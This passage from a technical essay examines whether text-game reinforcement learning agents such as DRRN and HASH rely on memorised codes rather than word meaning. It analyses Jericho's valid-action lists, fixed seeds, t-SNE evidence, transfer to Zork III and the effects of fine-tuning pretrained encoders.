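Renaming can't hurt a table, because a table never carries a value over from one text to another, as DRRN's encoders can. In the transcript that Hausknecht and colleagues published, Jericho's list includes "turn on lantern" when the agent enters the living room and "turn on brass" after it has moved the rug. Both commands refer to the same brass lantern. An encoder that reads the words can use what it learned about the first command to value the second, since they share "turn on". HASH has two unrelated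 codes and must learn the second value from scratch. The command for taking the sword also changes, from "take antiquity" to "take elvish", which share only "take".

The codes would also stop a human player from using what they already know, such as that an open window is a way into a house. This makes little difference to DRRN, because its encoders start untrained, without such knowledge.

This kind of generalisation, from old texts to similar new ones, matters when an agent keeps encountering new texts. An agent that replays the opening of one game thousands of times soon stops seeing new ones.

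### How small the table can be

Jain and colleagues make the obvious objection that a full lookup table is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. They rule out tables even for the seven small games they built about collecting food for a salad. Just ten objects, each in any of ten rooms, have ten billion possible arrangements.

But an agent needs values only for the situations it reaches. In the *Zork I* transcript, DRRN earns 10 points for entering the kitchen, 25 for entering the cellar and 4 for taking a painting, all within its first fifteen commands. These add up to 39 points, close to DRRN's average final score of 39.4 in the 2021 experiment. Jericho lists between 4 and 19 possible commands at each of those fifteen steps, 121 in total. A table of 121 values would be enough to replay the route, as long as the game responds the same way each time.

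A memorised route would also be useless in any other game, but the agent is trained and evaluated in the same one, with a limited amount of text. Yao and colleagues list this first among the reasons why the usual set-up invites overfitting. The agent's 800,000 commands would be enough to repeat the fifteen-command route more than 50,000 times.

Randomness would make a stored route less reliable, but Hausknecht and colleagues describe the transitions in these games as mostly deterministic. They do mark six of the twelve games in the 2021 experiment, including *Zork I*, *Dragon* and *Pentari*, as having solutions that change with the random seed. Fixing the seed makes a stored route more reliable in these games. In an example from *Frotz Environment*, a page of Jericho's documentation, the player attacks the troll in *Zork I*, misses and is beheaded. Under a fixed seed, a sequence of commands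 that once killed the troll will kill it every time. However, an extra command earlier on can change which random numbers the fight uses, and the observation doesn't show this change.

The rewards are fixed too. The kitchen is always worth 10 points, so a value the agent has learned stays correct. Rewards are also sparse, coming about every 9 moves in a human walkthrough of *Zork I* and every 39 in *Zork III*. Sparse rewards are harder for any agent to find, but they leave few facts to memorise and do little to make the encoders learn anything else.

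Points in text games tend to come in a nearly fixed order, so the current score shows roughly how far the player has got. Jain and colleagues gave their agent several output networks and used the score to choose which one to use. The score supplied some of the information that the agent would otherwise have had to work out from the text, and the agent learned faster than with a single network.

Finally, the list of valid actions makes the first reward easy to stumble on. From the start of *Zork I*, the shortest way into the kitchen takes four commands: "south", "east", "open window" and "west". Leaving out the commands that involve the leaflet, the lists in the transcript have 4, 3, 4 and 5 entries at these points. A player choosing at random would take this exact route once in

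$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 = 240$$

attempts, and there are longer routes as well. Choosing at random from the 115 million filled templates instead, the chance per attempt would be about one in $10^{32}$, somewhat better if synonyms count.

### What the list gives away

The list also reveals hidden facts: "unlock box" implies that there is a locked box, and "take off watch" implies that there is a watch. A subtler example is the large oriental rug in the living room of *Zork I*. A human player has to wonder whether the rug is worth moving, but the list includes "push rug", so moving it must do something. The list also has no command for the wooden door to the west, which the text describes as apparently nailed shut, so DRRN can't spend several moves on it as a person might.

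Neither DRRN nor HASH draws these inferences. The network $g$ scores one command at a time and never receives the whole list, so it cannot infer from "unlock box" that a box is present. The leaked facts help by narrowing the choice of commands. In the living room, HASH has nine codes to try, one of which uncovers the trap door. An agent can benefit from the hidden state this way without representing anything about rugs or boxes.

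The problem also occurs outside Jericho. *AutoHarness* (2026), which automatically writes helper code for language models that play games, uses 145 games from the TextArena collection. Some of them print the available moves with each observation. The researchers removed these hints from some games because the helper code could otherwise copy the legal moves from the prompt. They note that leaving the hints in gives better results.

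### The check with changing seeds

A fixed seed favours memorisation, so Yao and colleagues also ran one trial per game with a seed that changed between episodes. The average normalised scores of DRRN, HASH and INV-DY fell from 21%, 25% and 23% under the fixed seed to around 17% for all three, so HASH lost its small lead but still scored about as well as the others.

They argue that unexpected events lower the Q-values overall, but the agent can still memorise which observations and commands lead to high ones. In the three-move example, suppose that "west" succeeds only 80% of the time and that failure ends the episode with no reward. The three values then settle at 8, 7.2 and 6.48 instead of 10, 9 and 8.1, but the same commands are still the best ones.

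That works for random events, but random wording ought to be harder for HASH, because a reworded text gets a new code. *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (Zelinka, 2018) describes a game, *Star Court*, in which the player takes a job whose description varies at random, although the game treats all the jobs as the same state. If there were ten descriptions, HASH would have to learn about the same job under ten codes. Yao and colleagues say their games also paraphrase observations, but only occasionally. HASH also codes the reply, the location and the inventory separately, so a reworded reply would leave the other two codes unchanged. Changing the seed therefore tests how HASH handles random events much more than how it handles new wording.

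One trial per game is also weak evidence. Under the fixed seed, the difference between DRRN and HASH on *Pentari* alone moved a twelve-game average by three percentage points. A single unusual run could do the same here, so "all around 17%" is compatible with a real difference of a few points in either direction.

Yao and colleagues report that the drop occurred mainly on three games, *Dragon*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*, but HASH probably lost points on other games too. For its average to fall from 25% to 17%, its twelve normalised scores must fall by about 0.9 in total. Falling to zero on both *Zork* games would account for only 0.16 of that. To account for the rest, its score on *Dragon*, where scores can be negative, would have to fall from −5 to about −24. *Pentari* is the obvious candidate for the other losses, since HASH had the most to lose there. This is a guess, because the paper gives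 only the averages for this check.

Yao and colleagues' reason for fixing the seed is doubtful. They write that they were following the Jericho paper, but in its 2019 version Hausknecht and colleagues left the seed unset. The 2020 version, which Yao and colleagues cite, is more ambiguous. It describes five training runs per game with different environment seeds, which could mean one fixed seed for each run. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* presents the fixed seed as an optional feature, useful for exploration methods that need a deterministic game.

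Jericho's default setting may have added to the confusion. According to the current documentation, if a researcher specifies no seed, Jericho uses the one stored with the game's walkthrough, and it picks a changing seed only if there is none. If the software already worked this way in 2019, leaving the seed unset would have made some games deterministic without anyone intending it. The 2019 scores don't show whether this happened. DRRN averaged −3.5 on *Dragon* and 0.5 on *Zork III* that year, slightly better than under the fixed seed in 2021, but it had also trained on twice as many commands.

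This doesn't affect the main comparison, because DRRN and HASH played under the same fixed seed, but it matters when comparing the 2021 scores with those of 2019.

### Scoreboards and masked ladders

Agents that play from pictures take similar shortcuts. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving forward. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

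The game is deterministic enough that the agent can tell from the scoreboard how far it has got and learn which button to press at each point, even though the scoreboard shows no enemies, pits or platforms. The scoreboard works much like a hash code, because it identifies a point in the game without describing what is there.

Song and colleagues also measured how this habit affects performance on new levels, using 11 that the agents had never played. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on these levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. So the scoreboard, though useful on familiar levels, was somewhat harmful on new ones.

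Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, compared learning agents with people. They built a simple game of platforms and ladders, then replaced its graphics with unfamiliar ones, keeping the rules and layout the same. Forty people finished the original in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty needed two minutes and 6,500 key presses for the disguised version. A learning agent with a bonus for exploring needed about 4 million actions for either version.

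They then hid one kind of visual cue at a time. People played a larger game, with 120 players per version. The agent played versions of the small game, because the larger one was too hard for it.

| What the new graphics hid | People's average time, in minutes | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | – |
| What each object is | 4.3 | no significant change |
| Which things are objects at all | 7.7 | no significant change |
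| What one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | no significant change |
| Which platforms and ladders are alike | 7.6 | nearly twice as many actions |

With all of these cues hidden, people took 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 deaths in the original game. Many gave up, and many said they could solve this version only by memorising it, as the learning agents had been doing all along.

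The last row of the table is the closest match to HASH. In that version, every platform and ladder had its own texture, and the agent slowed down. In the other versions, it could still recognise a second ladder by its resemblance to the first. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, a design that responds similarly to similar image patches and so builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The averages include only the five runs per version in which the agent finished the game, so they may understate the harm.

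The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 2021 one, in which removing the similarity between texts did not lower DRRN's scores on average. Dubey and colleagues counted the actions an agent needed to finish a game, whereas Yao and colleagues compared scores at the end of a fixed amount of training. An agent that learned more slowly from codes but levelled off at the same score before training ended would do worse on the first measure and no worse on the second.

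## How training on reward alone distorts text representations

Unlike the fixed labels in a lookup table, the vectors that DRRN's encoders assign to texts change throughout training. Each update changes the weights of the encoders $f_o$ and $f_a$, which shifts the vectors of all texts, including those the agent has never seen. Only the TD loss guides these changes, and Yao and colleagues warn that the representation "might arbitrarily overfit to the Q-values" as a result.

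### What the TD loss leaves open

Let $\delta$ be the gap between the revised estimate and the old one. If we hold the revised estimate fixed, as is usual, a training step on one stored move pushes the observation's vector in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{TD}}{\partial f_o(o)} = 2\,\delta\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial f_o(o)}.$$

The derivative on the right points in the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest. Training therefore moves the vector along that line, farther when the gap is larger and not at all when it is zero. If two observations have the same Q-value for every command, the loss is the same whether the encoder gives them identical or different vectors.

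This does no harm as long as the agent plays only one game. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives the general result that a Q-learning agent can treat all situations with the same optimal Q-values as one and still arrive at the best policy. In their example, an agent moves around a grid that also has a colour and a counter. The agent always loses one point for raising the counter, whatever its value, so it can ignore the counter. It loses more points for raising the colour the higher the colour already is, so it has to keep track of the colour. If the counter opened a door in the next grid, an agent that had learned to ignore it would be stuck. Walsh and colleagues note that the variables selected from a few tasks may not be enough for a new one.

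The Q-values also change during training. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a deep Q-learning agent faces a series of prediction problems, one for each improvement in its play, and that its representation overfits to the current one. If an encoder's features fit the current Q-values perfectly, the only guarantee is that they can fit the next set at least as well as the current Q-values themselves could.

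The lantern in *Zork I* shows how this could hurt the agent. Until the agent first survives underground, having the lantern makes no difference to its points, so the encoder can give the living room with and without the lantern nearly the same vector without raising the training loss. Once the agent starts going through the trap door, "down" needs a high value with the lantern and a low value without it. Until the encoder separates the two vectors again, $g$ has to average the two values, just as MIN-OB does. HASH never has this problem, because its inventory codes differ from the start.

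Dabney and colleagues tested the idea on 57 Atari games. They saved each agent's network every 2 million frames and measured how well its features could fit the Q-values of networks saved up to 30 million frames later. Agents whose features fitted later Q-values better generally scored higher. When the researchers had an agent also predict the values of its own past policies, its mean and median scores roughly doubled. These agents read pixels, but they learned from the same kind of loss as text-game agents.

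Yao and colleagues' phrase "overfitting to the reward system" covers two problems. An encoder can overfit to one game, keeping whatever predicts points in *Zork I* and little that would help in other games. It can also overfit to one stage of a game, so that features learned from the first few dozen points help little later in the game.

However, the loss permits this distortion without requiring it. An untrained GRU already tends to give similar texts similar vectors, and some of that similarity may survive training. Some distortion may even be useful. Yao and colleagues point out that a key object mentioned in a few words of a long description can raise the Q-value a great deal. The agent may then play better if two nearly identical texts have very different vectors.

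### The map of *Zork I*

To look for overfitting to a stage, Yao and colleagues took the observations from a 350-step walkthrough of *Zork I* and ran them through the trained encoders. The agents had seen the first 30 observations often (scores from 0 to 45) and had never reached the last 170 (scores from 157 to 350). The researchers left out the 150 in between because some agents might have seen them. They plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep each point near its closest neighbours.

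On DRRN's map, the unseen observations lie apart from the seen ones, whatever they describe. The two groups mix on the map for INV-DY, whose encoders also had to predict which command led from one observation to the next. HASH scatters even the living room observations, but DRRN and INV-DY do not. So DRRN's encoder keeps some similarity between texts about the same place, though the map can't show whether this comes from training or from the GRU's starting state.

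T-SNE is a risky basis for a claim about separation. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose that points in the same group are at distance 1 and points in different groups at distance 3. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, subtracts the average distance within a group from the distance to the nearest other group and divides by the larger of the two:

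$$\frac{3-1}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives distances of $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{109} \approx 10.44$. The score is now

$$\frac{10.44-10.05}{10.44} \approx 0.04,$$

so the groups have almost merged, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture. Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the distances very slightly in different ways, and got strikingly different maps. Independent random vectors are at nearly equal distances too, so the HASH map is probably the least reliable of the three.

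The workshop version of the paper has a more reliable plot. Yao and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, to the first 200 observations of the walkthrough. They describe DRRN's unseen observations as bunched together and far from the seen ones. PCA drops the other directions, so observations can be farther apart than they look in the plot, but not closer. The gap between seen and unseen observations is therefore real, but the bunched observations might still differ in directions the plot leaves out. If they really are bunched, $g$ will give them similar Q-values and the agent will struggle to tell late situations apart.

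It is less certain that training on reward caused the gap, because late in the game the player visits other rooms and carries other things, so the texts themselves differ from the early ones. The same texts mix in the INV-DY map, which is some evidence that these differences alone don't explain the gap. A map from an untrained GRU would have been a better comparison, but neither version of the paper includes one.

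### Moving the encoders to *Zork III*

To test for overfitting to a game, Yao and colleagues froze encoders trained on *Zork I* and trained only the Q-network $g$ on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. They chose *Zork III* because they considered the two games the most similar pair in Jericho. The table also includes the scores of two agents that Hausknecht and colleagues ran on *Zork III* without any training on it.

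| Agent | Training on *Zork III* | Average score, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random stock commands | none | 0.2 |
| DRRN, encoders from *Zork I* | 10,000 steps | below HASH |
| HASH | 10,000 steps | about 0.3 |
| Best agent trained from scratch | 100,000 steps | about 0.4 |
| INV-DY, encoders from *Zork I* | 10,000 steps | about 1 |
| NAIL, hand-written rules | none | 1.8 |

HASH has nothing to transfer, so its score of 0.3 reflects only what $g$ learns in 10,000 steps from arbitrary labels. That score is therefore the right baseline for the other two. INV-DY's encoders beat the baseline and also beat ten times as much training from scratch. DRRN's encoders fell short of the baseline, so what they had learned in *Zork I* was less useful than random codes. Yao and colleagues suggest overfitting to the TD loss as a possible cause.

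DRRN may have scored below HASH in *Zork III* because its encoders bunch unfamiliar texts together. HASH gives every new description its own code, so $g$ can at least memorise. If DRRN's trouble is that it can't tell situations apart, the test would be weak evidence about whether its encoders had lost the meaning of words. Testing a frozen, untrained GRU would have helped here too. If it had also scored below HASH, the fault would lie with the GRU rather than with training on reward.

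The scores are also tiny. DRRN and HASH differ by less than a third of a point, and HASH is only a tenth of a point above random play. INV-DY's lead is larger, but it scores only one point out of seven, less than NAIL's 1.8. The scores come from one pair of games, chosen for their similarity. The result for INV-DY is encouraging, but the claim that DRRN's encoders are worse than random codes needs evidence from more games.

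### Starting from a language model

DRRN's encoders start out untrained, so training on reward has no knowledge of English to destroy. With a pretrained language model, it can destroy what the model has learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used pretrained models as encoders in an agent similar to DRRN and compared two ways of training it. In one, they froze the language model and trained only the rest of the network. In the other, they also fine-tuned the language model, updating its weights based on the game's rewards.

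They compared four main encoders:

- a hash encoder like the one in the 2021 experiment;
- GloVe, a fixed list of pretrained word vectors, followed by a GRU;
- Albert, a pretrained transformer, which gives a word different vectors in different contexts;
- RoBERTa, another pretrained transformer.

Besides *Zork I* and other Jericho games, the agents played TextWorld Commonsense, a set of generated games about tidying a house. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues built these games and described them in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020). The player earns points by putting objects where they belong, such as an apple in the refrigerator. Ten people rated whether the chosen places made sense, and 669 of their 700 ratings were positive. The training games use two thirds of the objects. One test set uses the same objects in different games, and a second uses only the remaining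 third, so it tests the agent on unfamiliar words.

Gruppi and colleagues trained each agent for 100 episodes of at most 50 moves and repeated this five times. The table gives average normalised scores on the two test sets, the first with familiar objects and the second with unfamiliar ones. All four transformers in the table, including the extra MPNet and XLNet, were frozen.

| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
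|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| GloVe and GRU | 0.83 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.26 |
| Albert | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.19 |
| MPNet | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| XLNet | 1.00 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.17 |

The paper highlights the medium games, where two or three objects are out of place in one room. With familiar objects, the hash agent scores 0.58, not far below the Albert agent's 0.66. It can learn that the code for a particular command tends to earn points and reuse it in a new game that offers the same command. With unfamiliar objects, the codes are new and the hash agent's score falls to 0.15, while the Albert agent's barely drops, to 0.65. Hash vectors and frozen Albert vectors are equally stable during training, so the difference between these agents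 comes from the meaning in Albert's vectors.

Albert's score of 0.65 is a favourable example, though. Its score drops by a third on the easy games and by more than half on the hard games. All four frozen transformers score below the GloVe agent on the hard games with unfamiliar objects. Oddly, the hash agent does worse on easy games than on medium ones when the objects are familiar.

Gruppi and colleagues also list scores for a plain DRRN, which fall only from 0.60 to 0.55 on the medium games. DRRN normally learns its encoders from reward alone. If this one did, its score is hard to reconcile with the idea that such encoders are useless for new words, but the paper doesn't explain how it was set up. The tables also omit fine-tuned language models, so they support the value of pretrained meaning but can't show whether fine-tuning destroys it.

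### The axe and the kitchen

The main evidence against fine-tuning is the training curves. In the medium tidying games and in *Zork I*, the scores of agents with a frozen language model rose quickly and levelled off, while those of agents with a fine-tuned model stayed much lower and never settled at a maximum. The same pattern appeared in *Detective*, *Pentari*, *Inhumane* and *Enchanter*. Gruppi and colleagues blame semantic degeneration, in which the language model loses the relations between words that it had learned from ordinary text as it fits the game's rewards.

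They illustrate this with two t-SNE maps of RoBERTa's word vectors, from before and after fine-tuning on *Zork I*. After fine-tuning, "bloody axe" is closer to "kitchen", while "egg" and "nest" are farther from "chicken". The researchers attribute the first change to the axe and the kitchen occurring together early in the game, around a reward. But the axe belongs to the troll, who stands underground a few rooms beyond the kitchen, so the two phrases may share little more than a place on the same well-rewarded route. Under the TD loss, that could be enough to draw them together. The egg and nest also lead to points, whereas the game never uses the word "chicken".

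These maps have the same weakness as the 2021 ones, and it matters more here because the argument depends on how far a few selected words moved between two separate maps. The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity of "bloody axe" and "kitchen" before and after training, which would have settled the question.

### Changing the words after training

Gruppi and colleagues also tested trained agents on games with altered text, which is better evidence. In one version, a language model paraphrased the text. In the other, the researchers replaced words with synonyms or more general terms from WordNet, a lexical database. They changed the observations, inventory and commands, but not the tasks.

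The agent with a frozen RoBERTa scored about as well as it did on the original text, both in the tidying games and in *Zork I*. The fine-tuned agent's score on *Zork I* fell, and the hash agent scored zero.

The hash agent was bound to fail on paraphrases, whatever it had learned, because a paraphrase gets a code unrelated to the original's. $g$ then receives an input unlike any in its training and returns an arbitrary Q-value. If the commands are also reworded, the agent can only guess.

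The hash agent's score of zero therefore doesn't show that the game requires an understanding of English. The agent would have learned the paraphrased game as well as the original if it had trained on it from the start. Its zero does provide a floor for comparing the other agents. The frozen agent was also given texts it had never seen, and it kept its score only because RoBERTa gives a paraphrase a vector close to that of the original. The 2021 experiment lacked this kind of test, which puts a familiar situation in new words. The frozen agent passed it, but that doesn't show that a DRRN trained from scratch would.

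### Lost meaning or shifting codes

Semantic degeneration could explain why the fine-tuned agent copes badly with new wording, but it is a poor explanation for that agent's low scores on the original text. Gruppi and colleagues report that the hash agent, which represents no relations between words, still learns to play the training games. Losing meaning can't by itself stop an agent from memorising a game, so something else must have gone wrong in fine-tuning.

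Gruppi and colleagues mention a likely explanation. While the language model is changing, its vector for the same observation differs from one episode to the next, so the rest of the network has to keep relearning what it had already learned.

A small example separates this from any loss of meaning. Suppose that vectors have two numbers, that $g$ is a simple weighted sum with weights $(10, 0)$, and that an observation has the vector $(1, 0)$. Its Q-value is 10. Now suppose that fine-tuning turns every vector by 90 degrees. The angles between them are the same as before, so "axe" is exactly as close to "sword" as it was and no word relation is lost. But the observation's vector is now $(0, 1)$, and its Q-value is

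$$10 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0.$$

The agent has to learn the value again, and if the vectors keep turning, it may never catch up.

Fine-tuning can also fail outright. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied BERT, RoBERTa and Albert on ordinary language tasks, where some training runs end up no better than always giving the most common answer. In the failed runs, the models forgot some of their language modelling without learning the new task, and the training signal nearly vanished in the lower layers. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that failed optimisation caused the forgetting, which many researchers had blamed for the failures. BERT also forgot some of its language modelling in the successful runs, but much less.

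Gruppi and colleagues cite a study by Mosbach and colleagues to support the idea that fine-tuning may be expected to damage meaning, but the study also suggests that the text-game agents may have trained badly. Mosbach and colleagues used a very small learning rate, 0.00002, and raised it gradually from zero at the start of training. A rate that suits a small GRU could badly damage a large transformer, and Gruppi and colleagues don't report which rate they used.

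One could test these explanations by freezing the fine-tuned language model after training, then training a new $g$ on the same game. If the score rose to the hash agent's level, the problem would have been the shifting vectors. If it stayed low, the problem would be that the encoder's vectors no longer distinguish situations. Testing the new agent on the paraphrased game would then show how much meaning the vectors still capture.

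The 2021 transfer test came close to this, though it used a second game. It kept DRRN's encoders frozen while training $g$ on *Zork III*, so shifting vectors can't explain why those encoders did worse than HASH. If that small difference is real, the encoders themselves caused it.

### Freezing and its alternatives

Freezing a pretrained encoder keeps its word relations intact and its vectors stable, so it is a sensible remedy whichever explanation is right. But a frozen encoder can't learn what words mean in a particular game, so only $g$ can learn this. Hausknecht and colleagues give the example of *Enchanter*, where the player casts spells such as "frotz" and "rezrov" and has to play to find out what they do.

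A less drastic option is to let the pretrained network change, with a penalty that limits how much. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tried several such penalties on agents that could already play part of a game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with a series of rooms, they trained an agent from the seventh room onward, then had it play from the beginning. Here too, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted the agent to one stage, as training on the early rooms eroded its skill in the later ones before it could reach them.

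The most successful penalty there compared the agent's choices with those of the original network on stored situations from the later rooms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the original network's policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much their action probabilities differ. With this penalty, the agent learned faster and scored higher. In *NetHack*, a similar penalty on the situations the agent was currently encountering raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000. Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse.

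These penalties protect skill at playing rather than relations between words, so a text agent would need a version that compares text vectors instead of action probabilities. Following earlier practice, Wołczyk and colleagues did not apply the penalties to the critic, the part of the network that estimates values. DRRN has no separate policy network to protect.

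## Where agents still need the words

HASH performed about as well as DRRN under conditions that suited HASH. The current text usually contained what the agent needed, Jericho supplied the commands, and the agent played only the game it had trained on. Removing any one of these conditions makes the game harder, but doesn't always make the meaning of the words more useful.

### Hidden state

A player at the open trap door in *Zork I* without a lantern needs to know where the lantern is, but the game may have last mentioned it several rooms ago. The problem is worse in the underground maze, where many rooms share the description "a maze of twisty little passages, all alike". An agent that reads only the current text often can't tell which room it is in, however well it understands that text.

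Gu and colleagues tackled this with more codes rather than better reading. Their agent, DRRN-LoG (the letters stand for "location graph"), keeps DRRN's text encoders and adds two hash vectors:

$$[f_1(o),\, f_2(i),\, f_3(l),\, H(m),\, H(d)]$$

The first three entries are the usual GRU vectors for the game's reply, the inventory and the location description. The symbol $m$ stands for a small map with the name and direction of each neighbouring room, so two maze rooms with different neighbours get different codes. The symbol $d$ stands for the latest description of every room the agent has visited, so its code changes once the lantern is gone from the living room. The network $g$ can learn which commands earn reward when that code is present, but it can't decode the lantern's location from it.

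To build the map, the agent steps in every direction, notes the name of the room it reaches and reloads the saved game. This makes heavy use of Jericho's save-and-load handicap, which lets the agent check adjacent rooms without using any turns.

Gu and colleagues tested DRRN-LoG on six games in which KG-A2C or MPRC-DQN, two more elaborate agents, had done well. MPRC-DQN, built by Guo and colleagues, looks up the most recent observations that share an object with the current one and reads them together. If the player is fighting the troll, for instance, it can retrieve the text describing the effect of the last blow.

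DRRN-LoG averaged a normalised score of 0.36, compared with 0.28 for DRRN, 0.34 for HASH, 0.27 for KG-A2C and 0.41 for MPRC-DQN. Most of MPRC-DQN's lead came from *Zork III*, where it scored 3.0 points to DRRN-LoG's 1.33. Over the other five games, the two were nearly equal, with MPRC-DQN at 0.41 and DRRN-LoG at 0.40. Gu and colleagues conclude that overcoming hidden state may not require advanced language processing, at least at the scores current agents reach.

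The gain over plain DRRN is harder to interpret. About half of it comes from *Pentari*, where DRRN-LoG scores 44.4 and DRRN scored 26.5 in 2021. But DRRN-LoG ran on a newer version of Jericho, and when Tuyls and colleagues reran plain DRRN on updated software, it scored 45.6 there without any map. DRRN-LoG also adds the inverse dynamics loss and an attention mechanism that matches words in the observation to words in the command, so the two codes may account for only part of the gain.

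The clearest evidence comes from *Zork I*, where Gu and colleagues removed one component at a time. Removing the code for the agent's location hurt much more than removing the code for the remembered descriptions. In another version, they replaced both codes with the true room number from the game's memory, and the average stayed at 0.36. The agent seems to have needed little information about the past beyond which room it was in.

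### One code for the whole game

If codes can solve the problem of hidden state, an agent might not need the text at all. Gu and colleagues tried this by removing all the GRUs from DRRN-LoG. They also tested an agent that received the game's true state as a single code, with and without the text encoders. The table gives the final scores and the 2021 scores for HASH.

| Game | DRRN-LoG | DRRN-LoG without text encoders | True state and text | True state only | HASH |
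|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 51.2 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 6.3 | 35.5 |
| *Zork III* | 1.33 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
| *Pentari* | 44.4 | 20.3 | 46.1 | 20 | 51.9 |
| *Detective* | 288.8 | 281.3 | 289.9 | 280 | 290 |
| *Ludicorp* | 16.7 | 10.2 | 15.9 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| *Inhumane* | 25.7 | 1.9 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 21.9 |
| **Average, normalised** | **0.36** | **0.21** | **0.37** | **0.22** | **0.34** |

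The averages understate how much removing the text encoders lowers scores, because the score on *Detective* barely changes and makes up more than half of the remaining total. Over the other five games, DRRN-LoG's average score falls from 0.27 to 0.10.

The last two columns show a surprising result. An agent given the exact state of the game scores far lower than HASH, which is given only what is on the screen, although neither uses the meaning of the words. *Zork III* is the only game where the agent given the exact state scores higher.

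Gu and colleagues attribute this to HASH encoding each part of an observation separately, so the code for one part can recur even when other parts change. With a single code for the whole state, opening the mailbox would change the code for every later situation, even in rooms where the player can't see the mailbox.

Suppose ten things outside the living room can each be in one of two conditions, such as open or shut. The living room then has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. Moving the rug is a good idea in all of them, but an agent with one code per state has to learn this separately for each state it reaches. HASH has to learn it only roughly once, because its location code is the same whatever the condition of things elsewhere, such as the mailbox.

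A small table is enough to replay a route if the agent follows the route exactly, but an agent that picks commands by the softmax formula keeps wandering off it. With a 20% chance of straying at each of ten steps, it completes the route without a detour only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. After a harmless detour, HASH soon meets codes it has seen before, because the description of a room such as the kitchen hasn't changed. An agent with one code for the whole state may meet only new codes for the rest of the episode.

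One result fits this account less well. Without its text encoders, DRRN-LoG still has a separate code for its surroundings that recurs whenever it returns to a room, yet it scores no better than the agent with the true state. But that code carries about as much information as MIN-OB's location name, and the other code changes whenever any remembered description changes. The inventory, which matters so much at the trap door, no longer has its own code.

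### Meaning or recurring parts

The table doesn't quite support Gu and colleagues' view that the drop confirms that semantics matter when there are many observations and commands. HASH has no semantics either, yet it averages 0.34, so most of the difference between 0.22 and 0.36 could come from recurring parts. The comparison lacks an agent with a separate code for each of the reply, the inventory, the location description, the map and the remembered descriptions. If that agent matched DRRN-LoG, the text encoders would have added nothing that codes couldn't supply.

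Even if HASH did worse than DRRN, the reason need not involve the meanings of English words. DRRN's encoders start with random weights, so nothing in them initially links lanterns to light. If every word in *Zork I* were consistently replaced with a made-up one, so that "lantern" became "blick" in every text and command, DRRN would on average learn exactly as well as before. HASH encodes each text as a whole, so it loses the information about which words different texts share.

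Text can therefore help DRRN because the same words recur in different texts. HASH gets a coarser version of this benefit from its three separate codes. During play, DRRN may also learn to treat two words alike because the game does. One could fairly call that learning their meaning, though DRRN would be learning it from a single game and from points.

The same goes for part of what MPRC-DQN does. It uses pretrained word vectors to read, but finding earlier texts that mention the troll only requires recognising the same word again. The more recent *MemPlan* (2026) depends more heavily on language. Its frozen language component turns each observation into facts, which requires knowing what the sentences mean. *MemPlan* combines these facts with remembered ones and guesses about what it hasn't seen, then passes the result to a conventional planning program. Even so, the game supplies the list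 of admissible commands.

### Proposing commands

A run of DRRN-LoG on *Zork I*, which Gu and colleagues print in full, shows how much that list can help an agent. The agent gets through the maze to a room where a cyclops blocks the staircase, and picks the command "odysse" from the list, whereas a human player would have to think of Odysseus. The cyclops flees when he hears the name of his father's deadly nemesis, and the agent earns 25 points by going up the stairs.

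Without the list, something has to generate the command, and codes are useless for that because a code like 0x6fc gives no hint that the agent could move a rug. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model for this. To build CALM, the Contextual Action Language Model, the researchers took GPT-2, a small pretrained language model with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that meets to play text games together. The transcripts cover 590 games, but the researchers left out every game they planned to test the agent on.

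Each training example pairs a command $a$ that the players typed with its context $c$, which consists of the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation. Training reduces

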